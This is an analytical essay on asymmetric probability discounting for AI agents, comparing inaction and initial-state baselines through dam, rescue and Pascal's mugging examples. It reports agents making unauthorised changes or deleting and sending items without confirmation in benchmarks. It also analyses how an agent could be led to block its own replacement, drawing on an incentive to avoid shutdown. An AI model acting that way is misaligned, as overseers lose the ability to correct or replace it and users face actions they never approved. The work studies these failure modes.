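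The rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and newer models have since appeared. The models did worst on ambiguous requests. For example, if a user asks the agent to forward an email and two emails fit the description, the list of permitted changes is empty and the agent should ask which one the user meant. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they changed something anyway 38.8% of the time.

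Other researchers label the tools themselves. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, which cites the relative reachability work as an ancestor, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) label each tool by whether it only computes, reads data, makes a correctable change, or does something the agent can't take back. Sending an email belongs in the last group, because the recipients will have read it. An agent must propose such an action and wait for the user to confirm. Before further training, the small model Qwen3-4B deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times on one set of test tasks. The paper also describes two related safeguards that work from outside the model. Progent (2025) gives each tool call only the privileges it needs, and POLAR (2026) blocks calls that are hard to reverse.

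Permissions deal easily with both conveyor belts, because nobody authorised the agent to touch the sushi or to put the vase back. But an agent that leaves the door open stays within its permissions unless somebody thought to require closing it. A list of permissions also doesn't determine which outcomes are gains and which are losses, whereas the older baselines at least supply an outcome that could serve as the zero point. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts unauthorised changes without estimating how much harm they do, so a misplaced comment and a message to the wrong client each count as one violation.

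## How would such a baseline serve as the zero for gains and losses?

An impact measure compares two states of the world, and many penalise any difference between them, whether for better or worse. An asymmetric discounter instead compares the utilities of the two states and must determine which is higher. To use a baseline as the zero point, the agent must therefore estimate the utility of the baseline outcome and keep the sign of the difference in utility.

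### From distance to difference

Relative reachability and attainable utility share a general form, which Krakovna and colleagues set out in 2019:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = Σ wₓ × f(Vₓ(s′ₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ))

The sum runs over sources of value x, each with a weight wₓ. For relative reachability, Vₓ is how easily the agent can reach state x, and for attainable utility it is how well the agent could do at goal x. The function f determines whether only decreases count, as in relative reachability, or both increases and decreases, as in attainable utility.

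An asymmetric discounter needs only one source of value, its own utility function U, and has no use for f. Let w be a state of the world, including the result of every chance event. For an option a and a baseline b, the difference that a makes in w is

D(a, w) = U(a, w) − U(b, w)

A positive difference from the baseline is a gain and a negative one is a loss. The agent applies the cumulative rule to these differences, ignoring any level of gain it is too unlikely to reach and counting all losses in full. Inaction is the most natural baseline to try, since Kosonen's state-by-state version of discounting also measures options against doing nothing.

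Impact measures were meant to protect things the designer forgot to mention, such as the vase. An asymmetric discounter's baseline can't do this, because if U contains nothing about vases, breaking one doesn't change utility, so it isn't a loss from any baseline. An impact measure also uses the baseline only to calculate a penalty and leaves the task reward alone, whereas an asymmetric discounter measures the benefits of the task from the baseline too, and may ignore some of them as a result.

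The closest precedent in AI research comes from Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*. They compare an action with a default action, which might be a placebo or a doctor's standard policy. If the person would have been better off under the default, the shortfall is harm, and if worse off, the excess is benefit. They prove that

expected benefit − expected harm = EU(a) − EU(b)

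where EU is expected utility. Their harm-averse agent then gives harm extra weight, at any probability. An asymmetric discounter gives harm its ordinary weight and leaves out some of the benefit, so its score for an option is

score(a) = EU(a) − EU(b) − expected value of the ignored gains

EU(b) is the same for every option, so it can't affect the ranking. The choice of baseline matters only because it determines which gains the agent ignores.

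### The dam

Suppose an agent looks after a dam. If the agent does nothing, the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, which would reduce utility by 1,000,000. An inspection would remove the risk but reduce utility by 10. An expected utility maximiser inspects, because the expected loss is 10 with an inspection and 100 without one.

An asymmetric discounter with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 reaches the same decision if the zero is the initial state, an intact dam. Doing nothing then scores −100, because the improbable loss of 1,000,000 counts in full, while the inspection brings a certain loss of 10.

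If the zero is inaction instead, doing nothing produces no gain or loss in any state, even the one where the dam bursts, because the dam bursts in the baseline too. Inspecting leaves the agent 10 worse off in nearly every state and 999,990 better off in the state where the dam would have failed. The agent ignores that gain because its chance is only 1 in 10,000.

| Zero | Option | Dam would hold (0.9999) | Dam would fail (0.0001) | Score |
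|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Do nothing | 0 | −1,000,000, in full | −100 |
| Initial state | Inspect | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Inaction | Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | Inspect | −10 | +999,990, ignored | about −10 |

The agent therefore does not inspect the dam, and would not even if the inspection cost 1 or the flood cost a billion. If the dam's chance of failing were above the threshold, at 1 in 500 for example, the averted flood would count and the agent would pay up to about 2,000 for the inspection. With the initial state as zero, the most the agent will pay falls smoothly as the risk falls, with no jump at the threshold.

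Kosonen describes a case with the same structure. A donor, Shivani, can give $10,000 to a malaria charity and save about two lives, or give it to AI safety research and reduce the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. Compared with doing nothing, the second donation makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. If Shivani ignores that possibility, the donation is worth no more than doing nothing, and the malaria charity is the better choice. Kosonen's rule discounts gains and losses alike, but ignoring only improbable gains would lead to the same choice, because with inaction as the zero a prevented catastrophe is a gain. The same reasoning applies to any improbable threat that would be carried out if the agent did nothing.

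### The same storm in both worlds

These scores depend on comparing the two options under the same chance events. If a storm would break the dam in the baseline, the same storm must arrive in the world where the agent acts. Other ways of making the comparison give different advice:

| Comparison with inaction | Do nothing | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Same storm in both worlds | 0 | about −10 |
| A separate storm drawn for each world | about −100 | about −10 |
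| Average outcome against average outcome | 0 | +90 |

Averaging gets the dam inspected, but it does so by turning a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge gain into a certain gain of 90, which leaves the agent no small probabilities to ignore. The same calculation turns a 1-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000,000, for which the agent gives up 10, into a certain gain of 990. An agent that averages first therefore maximises expected utility and loses its protection against Pascal's mugger.

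Averaging only the baseline is no better. Suppose the agent already holds a ticket with a 1-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000,000, so the average result of doing nothing is 1,000. If that average is the zero point, keeping the ticket is a loss of 1,000 in almost every state, plus an improbable gain that the agent ignores. Doing nothing then scores about −1,000 instead of 0, and the agent would sell the ticket for 1.

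A similar mistake occurs when the actual world and the comparison world have separate storms. Doing nothing scores −100, even though the agent has made no difference, because the agent counts the cases where the dam fails only in the actual world and ignores the equally common cases where it fails only in the comparison world.

For the person who might knock over a vase, Krakovna and colleagues proposed fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulation generates its chance events. Fixing the seed works for utilities too. If the vase is worth 10 and the person breaks it one time in ten, the baseline averages 9. An idle agent would look responsible for a loss of 9 if the person broke the vase and a gain of 1 if not. With the seed fixed, the difference from the baseline is zero in both cases.

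Outside a simulation, the agent needs a causal model instead. Richens and colleagues use models in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and a random noise term. The agent can run the model twice with the same noise, once with its action and once with the default. For the dam, the noise would include the rainfall and any hidden cracks in the concrete.

Their medical example shows that two treatments can have the same survival rate but differ in the harm they do. Half the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But the first treatment harms nobody, while the second kills some patients who would have lived without it, 10% of all those treated. Identifying this harm requires comparing each patient's outcome with what would have happened to the same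 patient without treatment.

### When there is no shared event

Sometimes it isn't clear what the two worlds should share. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) consider a player who can keep a gamble with a 1/6 chance of death or switch to one with a 1/7 chance. They treat the two results as independent. Switching then has a 6/42 chance of saving a player who would have died and a 5/42 chance of killing one who would have lived. If a life saved counts for half as much as a life lost, switching scores 3/42 − 5/42, or −1/21, so the player keeps the more dangerous gamble.

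Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is to average over each gamble before applying the asymmetry, which gives switching a score of +1/84. They don't recommend this in every case. Suppose two snakebite antidotes fail for people with different genetic conditions, one affecting 1/6 of the population and the other 1/7. The odds are the same as before, but switching antidotes now sacrifices particular people to save others, so a doctor might reasonably hesitate.

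Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the asymmetry is coherent. They prove that an agent can satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility while caring about what would have happened otherwise, provided its preferences range over the actual and counterfactual outcomes together. They also apply the roulette numbers to a judge who can release defendants or demand cash bail. Bail reduces the share of defendants rearrested from 1/6 to 1/7, but it causes the rearrest of 5/42 of defendants, who would not have been rearrested if released. A judge who puts more weight on avoiding that harm may choose release. In their view, averaging first removes the asymmetry, and different ways of averaging give conflicting results.

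Their proof supports giving extra weight to harm, as Richens and colleagues do, but it doesn't extend to a probability threshold. One of its axioms, independence, requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. Kosonen shows that even the better versions of probability discounting violate this axiom, which exposes the agent to a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

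The dam illustrates the violation, again with inaction as the zero. Suppose the roll of a ten-sided die decides which dam the agent is put in charge of. One side gives it a dam with a 1 in 500 chance of failing, and the other nine give it a perfectly safe one. Once the agent has the risky dam, it prefers to pay 10 for an inspection. Before the roll, the chance that an inspection would avert a flood is only 1 in 5,000, so the agent prefers a plan without one.

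Pairing the events is still a problem for roulette, because the two gambles involve different spins and there may be no fact about how the other spin would have gone. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) discusses the same example, rejects the assumption that everything has a determinate cause, and treats the results as independent. The dam is easier, because an inspection doesn't change the weather. A workable approach is to hold fixed whatever the agent's action can't affect and accept that the rest depends on the model.

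That dependence would remain even with unlimited records. Sawant and Stensrud point out in *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) that a trial shows how often each outcome follows each treatment, but never one patient's outcomes under both treatments. Koch and Imai prove in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) that trial data can settle the comparison between options only if the measure of loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. The plain difference U(a, w) − U(b, w) has this form, but loses it once the agent treats gains and losses differently.

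Suppose records show that uninspected dams fail 1 time in 10,000 and inspected dams 1 time in 20,000. The inspectors may find half of the faults and do no damage, in which case inspecting scores about −10 with inaction as the zero. Or they may find every fault, but ruin one sound dam in 20,000 by drilling. The failure rates are the same, but inspecting now causes improbable losses worth 50, so it scores about −60. An expected utility maximiser would inspect in either case, without needing to know which explanation was true.

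### Better in every state, but ranked lower

Even when the agent knows exactly what would happen in each state, it can discard the wrong states. In Kosonen's baseline state discounting, the agent compares each option separately with the status quo. It groups the states that give the same pair of outcomes, drops any group whose probability is below the threshold, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1.

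Kosonen's example of the machine that picks a number shows how this goes wrong. The status quo pays nothing and the threshold is again 0.03:

| Number drawn | Probability | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 0.49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | 0.01 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | 0.01 | $100 | $100 |
| 52 to 100 | 0.49 | $0 | $0 |

For A, the agent drops only the number 51. The $10 prize has a probability of 0.5 out of the remaining 0.99, so A is worth about $5.05. For B, both 50 and 51 pay $100, and their combined probability of 0.02 is still low enough to ignore. The agent drops both, leaving a 0.49 chance of $10 out of 0.98, which is worth $5. It therefore prefers A.

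This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is no worse in any state and better in some possible state. The agent counts the number 50 when it evaluates A but not when it evaluates B, so improving the prize on that number removes the prize from the calculation. Scaling up the probabilities doesn't cause the violation, because without that step A is still worth more ($5) than B ($4.90).

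The cumulative rule avoids this violation for any fixed baseline, because a larger gain still counts towards every smaller level. If B is at least as good as A in every state, B has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of gain, and its losses are no larger. B therefore can't score lower than A. If B is also better in a state with positive probability, the tie-break by full expected utility ensures that B ranks above A.

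A fixed baseline also prevents the agent's preferences from running in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud describe three hypothetical options for tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Option | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

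However outcomes are paired across the options, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who compares the options in pairs and always picks the one that helps more patients than it harms can therefore go in a circle. An agent that measures all three options from one baseline gives each a single score, so its ranking can't be circular.

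The cumulative rule can't guarantee stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility and a higher chance of reaching some level. Kosonen notes that discounting relative to a baseline must sometimes violate this principle. For example, a free inspection by the inspectors who drill would halve the chance of a flood, but with inaction as the zero it would score about −50, so the agent would send them away.

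## Do interference and offsetting survive the move to gains and losses?

Interference and offsetting do not survive in their original form. Both faults come from penalising any difference from the baseline, even a good one such as a person eating sushi or a vase being saved. An asymmetric discounter treats an improvement on the baseline as a gain, so it has no reason to take the sushi away or put the vase back on the belt. But it treats gains and losses differently when they are improbable, which creates new kinds of interference and offsetting in those cases.

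### Other people's long shots

Naiff and Goel set aside the initial-state baseline because an agent that forces the world back to its starting state would cause stagnation. An asymmetric discounter that uses the initial state as its zero avoids this because it counts any improvement with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance, whoever causes it, and the improvements from ordinary helpful activity are much more likely than that.

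Problems arise with ambitious projects that will probably have no effect. Suppose some people begin a project with a 1 in 2,000 chance of raising utility by 1,000,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of lowering it by 100,000. The agent can stop the project, which would lower utility by 1. The project's expected value is 500 − 10 = 490, so an expected utility maximiser would let it continue.

| Zero | Option | Success (0.0005) | Disaster (0.0001) | No effect (0.9994) | Score |
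|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Allow | +1,000,000, ignored | −100,000, in full | 0 | −10 |
| Initial state | Stop | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Inaction | Allow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | Stop | −1,000,001, in full | +99,999, ignored | −1 | about −501 |

If the initial state is the zero point, the agent counts the possible disaster but not the possible success, so it stops the project, even if success would be worth a billion. If inaction is the zero point, stopping the project takes away a success that people might otherwise have had. That loss counts in full, so the agent doesn't interfere. Its reasoning is still partly flawed, since it also ignores the disaster it could have prevented, just as it ignored the flood at the dam.

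This interference is more selective than the kind in the sushi restaurant. If the chance of success were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, the agent would count the gain at 1,000 and allow the project. The people at risk of interference are those working on something that will almost certainly fail but would matter enormously if it worked, such as an unpromising line of medical research.

Replacing the agent could be a project of this kind. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner warned that measuring impact from the current state gives an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because being switched off greatly reduces what it can achieve. An asymmetric discounter doesn't object to losing abilities unless its utility function values them. But if its successor had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being vastly better and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, then with the numbers above and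 the initial state as zero, the agent would accept a loss of 1 to block the replacement.

The initial-state zero also makes the decision depend on unrelated events. It is a single level of utility, so anything else that might raise utility above that level affects the calculation. Suppose a vaccine trial elsewhere has a 1 in 100 chance of raising utility by 1,000,000. The chance of a gain that large is then above the threshold with or without the project, and the project raises that chance by almost 1 in 2,000. Under the cumulative rule, the agent values this increase at about 495 and allows the project.

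Kosonen raises the same problem for versions of discounting that measure from a fixed level of utility. If an agent has a non-negligible chance of an equally enormous payoff for some other reason, such as going to heaven, the agent no longer ignores the payoff that Pascal's mugger promises. With inaction as the zero, the vaccine trial has the same result in both worlds, so it cancels out.

### Choosing the starting date

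An initial-state zero also requires a choice of date. Suppose a chemical spill in March, in which the agent had no part, ruins a river and leaves the world 1,000,000 worse off. The agent can give up 10 to try a remedy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of restoring the river completely. If the agent started in February, it measures from the clean river. The remedy would reduce a loss, so the agent values the chance at 100 and tries the remedy. If the agent started in April, it measures from the ruined river. Restoring the river would then be an improbable gain, so the agent ignores the chance and keeps its 10.

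Under the cumulative rule, improvements don't cause the same disagreement. Suppose the river was dirty in February and volunteers cleaned it in March. The February agent now counts the clean river as a certain gain, and the April agent starts from a clean river. If there is then a 1 in 10,000 chance that the river will be ruined again, both agents will give up to 100 to prevent it. The February agent does so because the cumulative rule counts the drop from 1 to 0.9999 in its chance of keeping the gain.

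An early starting date therefore makes the agent more willing to pay for unlikely remedies when the world has become worse since then. Whoever starts the agent thus has some control over the zero. Restarting the February agent in April would end its interest in the river, so someone selling a dubious remedy would prefer it to keep the old date. A software agent may not even have a clear starting date. The developer may have released the model a year ago, the customer may have installed it last month, and the current task may have begun this morning.

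A zero point based on inaction since deployment also needs a starting date, but the spill happens both in the actual world and in the world where the agent did nothing. Only the consequences of the agent's own actions can therefore count as gains or losses.

### Why the vase stays off the belt

Lindner and colleagues attribute harmful offsetting to the task reward, because in all but simple tasks designers can't reward every good consequence, such as an unbroken vase. The impact penalty then applies to the good consequences they leave out.

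An asymmetric discounter has no such penalty. If an intact vase is worth 10, saving it puts the agent 10 above inaction, and returning it to the belt would lose that 10. Even if the utility function rewarded only lifting the vase, the agent would gain nothing by putting it back. The agent still has a reason to close the front door behind it, however unlikely the wind is to break anything, because a vase broken that way would be a loss compared with inaction.

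The agent may still abandon its own long shots. Suppose the agent itself launched the project in the earlier example, when the odds looked better, and the chance of success has since fallen to 1 in 2,000. The project doesn't exist in the inaction world, so success would be an improbable gain, which the agent ignores. Continuing scores −10 because of the possible disaster, while cancelling loses 1 and so scores −1. An agent with this zero point would therefore accept a loss of 1 to end its own project, even though it would refuse a gain of 400 for stopping a stranger's identical project.

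### Paying to repair past harm

An agent can also end up below zero. Naiff and Goel note that it might have a large impact to undo because it acted before it was trying to limit its impact, or because some other incentive outweighed the limit. They worry that it would then reverse its actions as far as possible, without considering the harm the reversal might do. An asymmetric discounter would give that harm full weight, even if it were improbable, provided its utility function includes the people affected.

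Suppose the agent has left the world 1,000,000 units worse off than if it had never acted, so its total is −1,000,000. A repair uses up 10 units of value and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of undoing all the damage. With the repair, the total will almost certainly be −1,000,010 but has a small chance of being −10, which gives an expected total of −999,910. None of these outcomes is above zero, so the agent counts them all and makes the repair.

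If a storm had caused the same damage, the damage would also exist in the inaction world, so repairing it would be an improbable gain and the agent wouldn't attempt it. Many people do think they owe more to the victims of their own mistakes than to the victims of a storm, but the zero measures the agent's net effect on the world, which is a poor guide to what it owes. If the agent has caused 1,000,000 of harm and 2,000,000 of unrelated good, it is 1,000,000 above zero, so undoing the harm would be an improbable gain and the agent wouldn't try.

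The agent therefore has to keep a record of its past, and a discovery about that past can change what it should do now. Kosonen notes a similar consequence of measuring from a fixed level of total value, including past value, and compares it to the Egyptology objection in population ethics. If what matters is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, then whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems irrelevant. An agent's own record is less remote than ancient Egypt, but it may still be irrelevant to whether a repair is a good use of 10.

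A swindler can exploit an agent that is below zero, although there is a limit. Let the deficit be D, the price c, and the chance of the promise being genuine p, which is below the threshold. If the promised prize is large enough to bring the agent back to zero or above, the agent counts only the part that gets it to zero. Its scores are

refuse: −D

pay: −(1 − p) × (D + c)

so it pays only if c is less than pD/(1 − p), which is almost exactly pD when p is small. The size of the prize does not appear in this limit. With a deficit of 1,000,000 and a 1-in-a-million chance, the agent will pay about 1, whether the swindler promises a million or a quadrillion. An expected utility maximiser would pay more for each larger promise.

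Each payment increases the deficit, so the swindler can charge slightly more next time. With a 1 in 10,000 chance and the same deficit, the first payment could be about 100, and the deficit would double after roughly 7,000 payments. By then the agent should have stopped believing the promises.

A false accusation is more dangerous, because the accuser can make up the deficit. Suppose a stranger writes that a file the agent deleted last year has set off a disaster that nobody has noticed yet, worth −1,000,000,000,000,000, and offers to fix it for 10. The agent gives the story 1 chance in a billion. If the story is true, the disaster wouldn't have happened in the inaction world, so it counts in full as a loss. Refusing therefore scores −1,000,000, so the agent pays the 10.

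The stranger has presented a gift as a repair, and can raise the stakes as freely as Pascal's mugger. The limit of pD holds only if the agent knows roughly how much harm it has done. A complete log of the agent's actions would help it reject some accusations, but the log wouldn't show all the consequences of those actions.

### Risking what the agent has already achieved

One might expect an agent far above zero to become careless. Suppose it has left the world 1,000,000 better off than inaction would have, and can take a shortcut that adds 1 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out the gain.

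Under the cumulative rule, the agent refuses the shortcut. Taking it would lower the chance of keeping at least 1,000,000 from 1 to 0.9999, which reduces its value by 100 and outweighs the extra 1. All the gains are likely, so the agent ignores none of them and makes the same choice as an expected utility maximiser.

Kosonen has a related example with a threshold of 0.02. Option A has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise pays $10, while option B pays a certain $1. An agent with no money ignores the possible loss and picks A. An agent that already has $2,000, and measures from having nothing, picks B. With A, this agent is certain to keep at least $1,000 and has a 99% chance of reaching $2,010, so A is worth about $2,000, while B is worth $2,001.

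Kosonen's rule ignores improbable losses as well as improbable gains, so whether the $1,000 loss counts depends on the agent's existing wealth. Under the asymmetric cumulative rule, the loss counts for both agents, and both pick B. Wealth doesn't affect how they treat losses, but whether an improbable gain counts still depends on the agent's deficit.

The state rule gives the opposite answer about the shortcut. If the shortcut fails, the agent ends up exactly at zero, and it ignores that outcome because it is improbable and not below zero. When the agent scales up the remaining probability, as in Kosonen's version, the shortcut is worth 1,000,001 and standing still is worth 1,000,000, so the agent takes the shortcut.

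The agent then behaves oddly. If failure would leave the world 1 worse off than inaction, the outcome is below zero, so the agent counts it and refuses the shortcut. It will risk losing 1,000,000 for an extra 1, but not 1,000,001. It would accept a package of ten shortcuts, because the chance that at least one fails is just under 1 in 1,000, but refuse a package of eleven. If offered the shortcuts one at a time, it takes them all, and after 10,000 there is a 63% chance that the original gain is gone.

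An agent can be in this position without having achieved much. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing since the start is an unsafe baseline if the agent takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the agent did nothing, the car would soon crash, so merely keeping it on the road puts the agent far above zero. Under the state rule, the agent would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash to arrive a minute earlier, provided the crash was no worse than the one inaction would have caused. Under the cumulative rule, it would treat the passengers' safety as a nearly certain gain and give full weight to the chance of losing it.

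### House money and breaking even

People also take different risks depending on whether they are ahead or behind. In experiments with real money, Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, found that people take more risks after a win (the house-money effect). As summarized in *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, people treat later losses as smaller winnings until they have lost what they won. After a loss, they usually become more cautious, unless a gamble offers a chance to win the money back (the break-even effect).

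An agent following the state rule resembles a gambler with house money, because it will risk everything it has gained as long as it doesn't fall below zero. The repair example resembles the break-even effect, because a deficit makes the agent pay for a remedy that it would otherwise ignore. This happens under both rules, so an agent following the cumulative rule has a version of the break-even effect without the house-money effect.

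The human evidence is less secure than the names suggest. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (Li and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of the choices with 504 people online. These participants imagined the wins and losses, whereas the MBA students in the original experiments played for money.

| Earlier result | Gamble | Alternative | Took the gamble, original | Took the gamble, replication |
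|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | No change | 70% | 28% |
| Lost $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | No change | 40% | 17% |
| Lost $30 | One-third chance of winning $30 | A sure $10 | 60% | 24% |

In the replication, as in the original, people gambled more often after a win than after a loss. But most of them refused the gamble even after winning. All three questions included an earlier result, so the replication can't show whether winning made people bolder or losing made them more cautious. Li and Feldman also doubt that the third choice shows a desire to break even. They think more people accepted the third gamble than the second because they couldn't lose any more money by taking it.

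The wider theory of mental accounting, which says that people sort money into separate accounts and treat it differently in each, has held up better. *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries* (Priolo, Stablum and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of its predictions on 5,589 people. Every scenario replicated when the countries were pooled, and about 90% of the effects replicated within individual countries.

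Mental accounts may also explain why some studies find more risk-taking after a loss and others find less. Imas (2016) showed in *The Realization Effect* that the response depends on whether the loss has been realised, or settled. People took fewer risks after a realised loss but more after a paper loss. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2021) found the same pattern for gains, but only for lotteries with a small chance of a large prize.

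Settling an account this way resembles Vika's proposal to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward. If the agent restarted its baseline after gaining the 1,000,000, losing that gain would count as a loss, and even the state rule would make it refuse the shortcut. But restarting would also make any harm the agent had already done part of the new baseline. A 1 in 10,000 chance of repairing that harm would then count as an improbable gain, which the agent would ignore.

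## Does an inaction zero stop improbable threats without neglecting rare disasters?

An agent that uses inaction as its zero point doesn't give in to improbable threats, but for the same reason it doesn't inspect the dam. In both cases the harm would happen if the agent did nothing, so preventing it counts as an improbable gain, which the agent ignores.

### The original mugging

Pascal's mugging was first presented as a threat and only later as an offer. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. That number is too large to write out, since even the far smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that take longer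 programs to describe. Because a short program can compute 3^^^^3, the stranger can threaten that many people without making his story much less probable. A person would dismiss the threat, but the AI would multiply the number of victims by the probability and pay him.

Suppose, with smaller numbers, that the stranger demands 10. The agent believes there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that refusing will cause a loss of 1,000,000,000, which paying would prevent. It ignores gains with a probability below 1 in 1,000.

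| Zero | Option | Threat empty (0.999999) | Threat genuine (0.000001) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Refuse | 0 | −1,000,000,000, in full | −1,000 |
| Initial state | Pay | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Inaction | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | Pay | −10 | +999,999,990, ignored | about −10 |

If the agent measures from the initial state, it pays, as an expected utility maximiser would. It would pay up to 1,000, and the stranger could get more by threatening something worse. If it measures from inaction, the baseline already includes keeping the 10 and whatever the stranger does next, so the agent refuses however large the threat is.

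Yudkowsky later retold the story as a rescue in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), where the stranger offers to save the same number of people in his simulations from dying. An agent with an inaction zero has no reason to treat the two versions differently, since in both, people die if it keeps its five dollars and live if it pays.

It also has no reason to distinguish either version from the dam. Let L be a loss that will happen with probability p if the agent does nothing, and let c be the cost of preventing it. If p is below the threshold, doing nothing scores 0 and prevention scores −(1 − p)c, which is almost exactly −c. That score does not depend on the size of the loss or its source.

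A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would separate this dam, which fails 1 time in 10,000, from this stranger. But a better dam might fail 1 time in 10 million, and a better liar might persuade the agent to give his story a 1 in 50,000 chance. To inspect dams and refuse strangers reliably, the agent needs information that an inaction zero doesn't provide, such as who created the risk or how good the evidence for it is.

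### Threats against carrying on

A stranger who knows how the agent calculates can change his demand. Suppose the agent is partway through a task, finishing it is worth 5, and the stranger says he will cause a loss of 1,000,000,000 if the agent carries on. Stopping scores 0. Carrying on almost certainly brings 5, but it also has a 1-in-a-million chance of triggering the loss, which the agent counts in full. Carrying on therefore scores about −995, so the agent stops. It would also stop if it measured from the initial state.

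The stranger can make money this way too. Suppose the agent's work over the coming month is worth 50, and he threatens to cause the loss if it does any of that work without first paying him 10. Doing nothing scores 0, working without paying scores about −950, and paying and then working scores 40, so the agent pays. It would pay nearly 50 if he asked, but never more, because then it would score below 0. An inaction zero therefore limits what a stranger can extort to the value of the agent's work, whereas with an initial-state zero the limit rises with the size of the threat. This gives the agent some protection, but not much if its work is valuable.

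Stopping is sometimes right. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the example of someone shouting "One more step, and you are dead!" The speaker may have a gun or may have noticed a rock about to fall. An agent that counts improbable losses in full will stop for the rock, as its designer presumably wanted, but it will also give in to the gunman's threat.

Threats can also point in opposite directions. Yudkowsky thought the original version of Pascal's wager was easy to answer because there are so many possible gods, including a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. Some readers of his post said the same about the mugger, who might kill his victims only if someone pays him. An expected utility maximiser can weigh these possibilities against each other, but an agent with an inaction zero can't. Suppose one stranger has a 1 in a million chance of causing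 the loss if the agent carries on, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the same loss if it stops. The agent stops, even though stopping is ten times as dangerous, because it counts the loss that carrying on might cause and ignores the one that carrying on might prevent.

Someone can also profit directly from the agent's inaction. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes how to ruin a person who treats probabilities of 1 in 20 or less as zero, by rolling a twenty-sided die with him and paying him a penny on every number except 20, on which he loses a fortune. An asymmetric discounter would refuse to play because it counts the improbable loss. But suppose a swindler enters the agent in a similar game without asking. The die has 2,000 sides, and the agent wins 1 on all but one of them and loses 1,000,000 on the last. The agent can leave for free. If it measures from inaction, which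 here means staying, then leaving brings an almost certain loss of 1 and an improbable gain that it ignores. It therefore stays in a game with an expected loss of about 499. An agent that measured from its position before the swindler entered it in the game would leave.

### Giving up on a rescue

The disaster in the dam case is improbable, so some people might not mind an agent overlooking it. The same reasoning applies to disasters that are certain.

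Suppose the world will lose 1,000,000 unless an agent prevents it. The agent can attempt a rescue that costs 10 and succeeds 1 time in 2,000, so the attempt saves 500 in expectation before its cost. If the zero point is the outcome of inaction, the baseline already includes the disaster. An attempt will probably leave the agent 10 below zero, and the chance of ending up 999,990 above it is too small to count, so the agent doesn't try. If the zero point is the initial state, doing nothing scores −1,000,000 and an attempt scores −999,510 in expectation, so the agent tries.

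A search party looking for a lost child in bad weather, or a doctor with an unproven drug for a dying patient, can be in this position. They know what will happen if they do nothing, and the only improbable outcome is that their help works.

The threshold also makes the agent inconsistent about repeated attempts. Two independent attempts have a combined chance of success just under 1 in 1,000, so the agent wouldn't plan to make two. Three attempts have a chance of about 1 in 667, and a plan to make all three scores about 1,470. If the agent adopts that plan, fails on the first attempt and then reconsiders, it stops, because the two remaining attempts together fall below the threshold. It has then spent 10 on a single attempt, though it would never have chosen to make just one.

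### Is it a threat or an offer?

Philosophers have argued about zero points for threats since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that threats and offers are difficult to distinguish because they have the same form. In both, one person will bring about some consequence if and only if another person does a certain thing. A robber could say "Your money or your life", and a company selling a life-saving drug could in effect say the same. To tell them apart, Nozick compared the proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat would leave the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not.

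But "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Kiener, in *Coercion*, quotes the example Nozick used to separate these meanings. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day he says that he won't beat him the next morning if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick let the recipient's preference decide between the baselines, and the slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the owner is threatening him.

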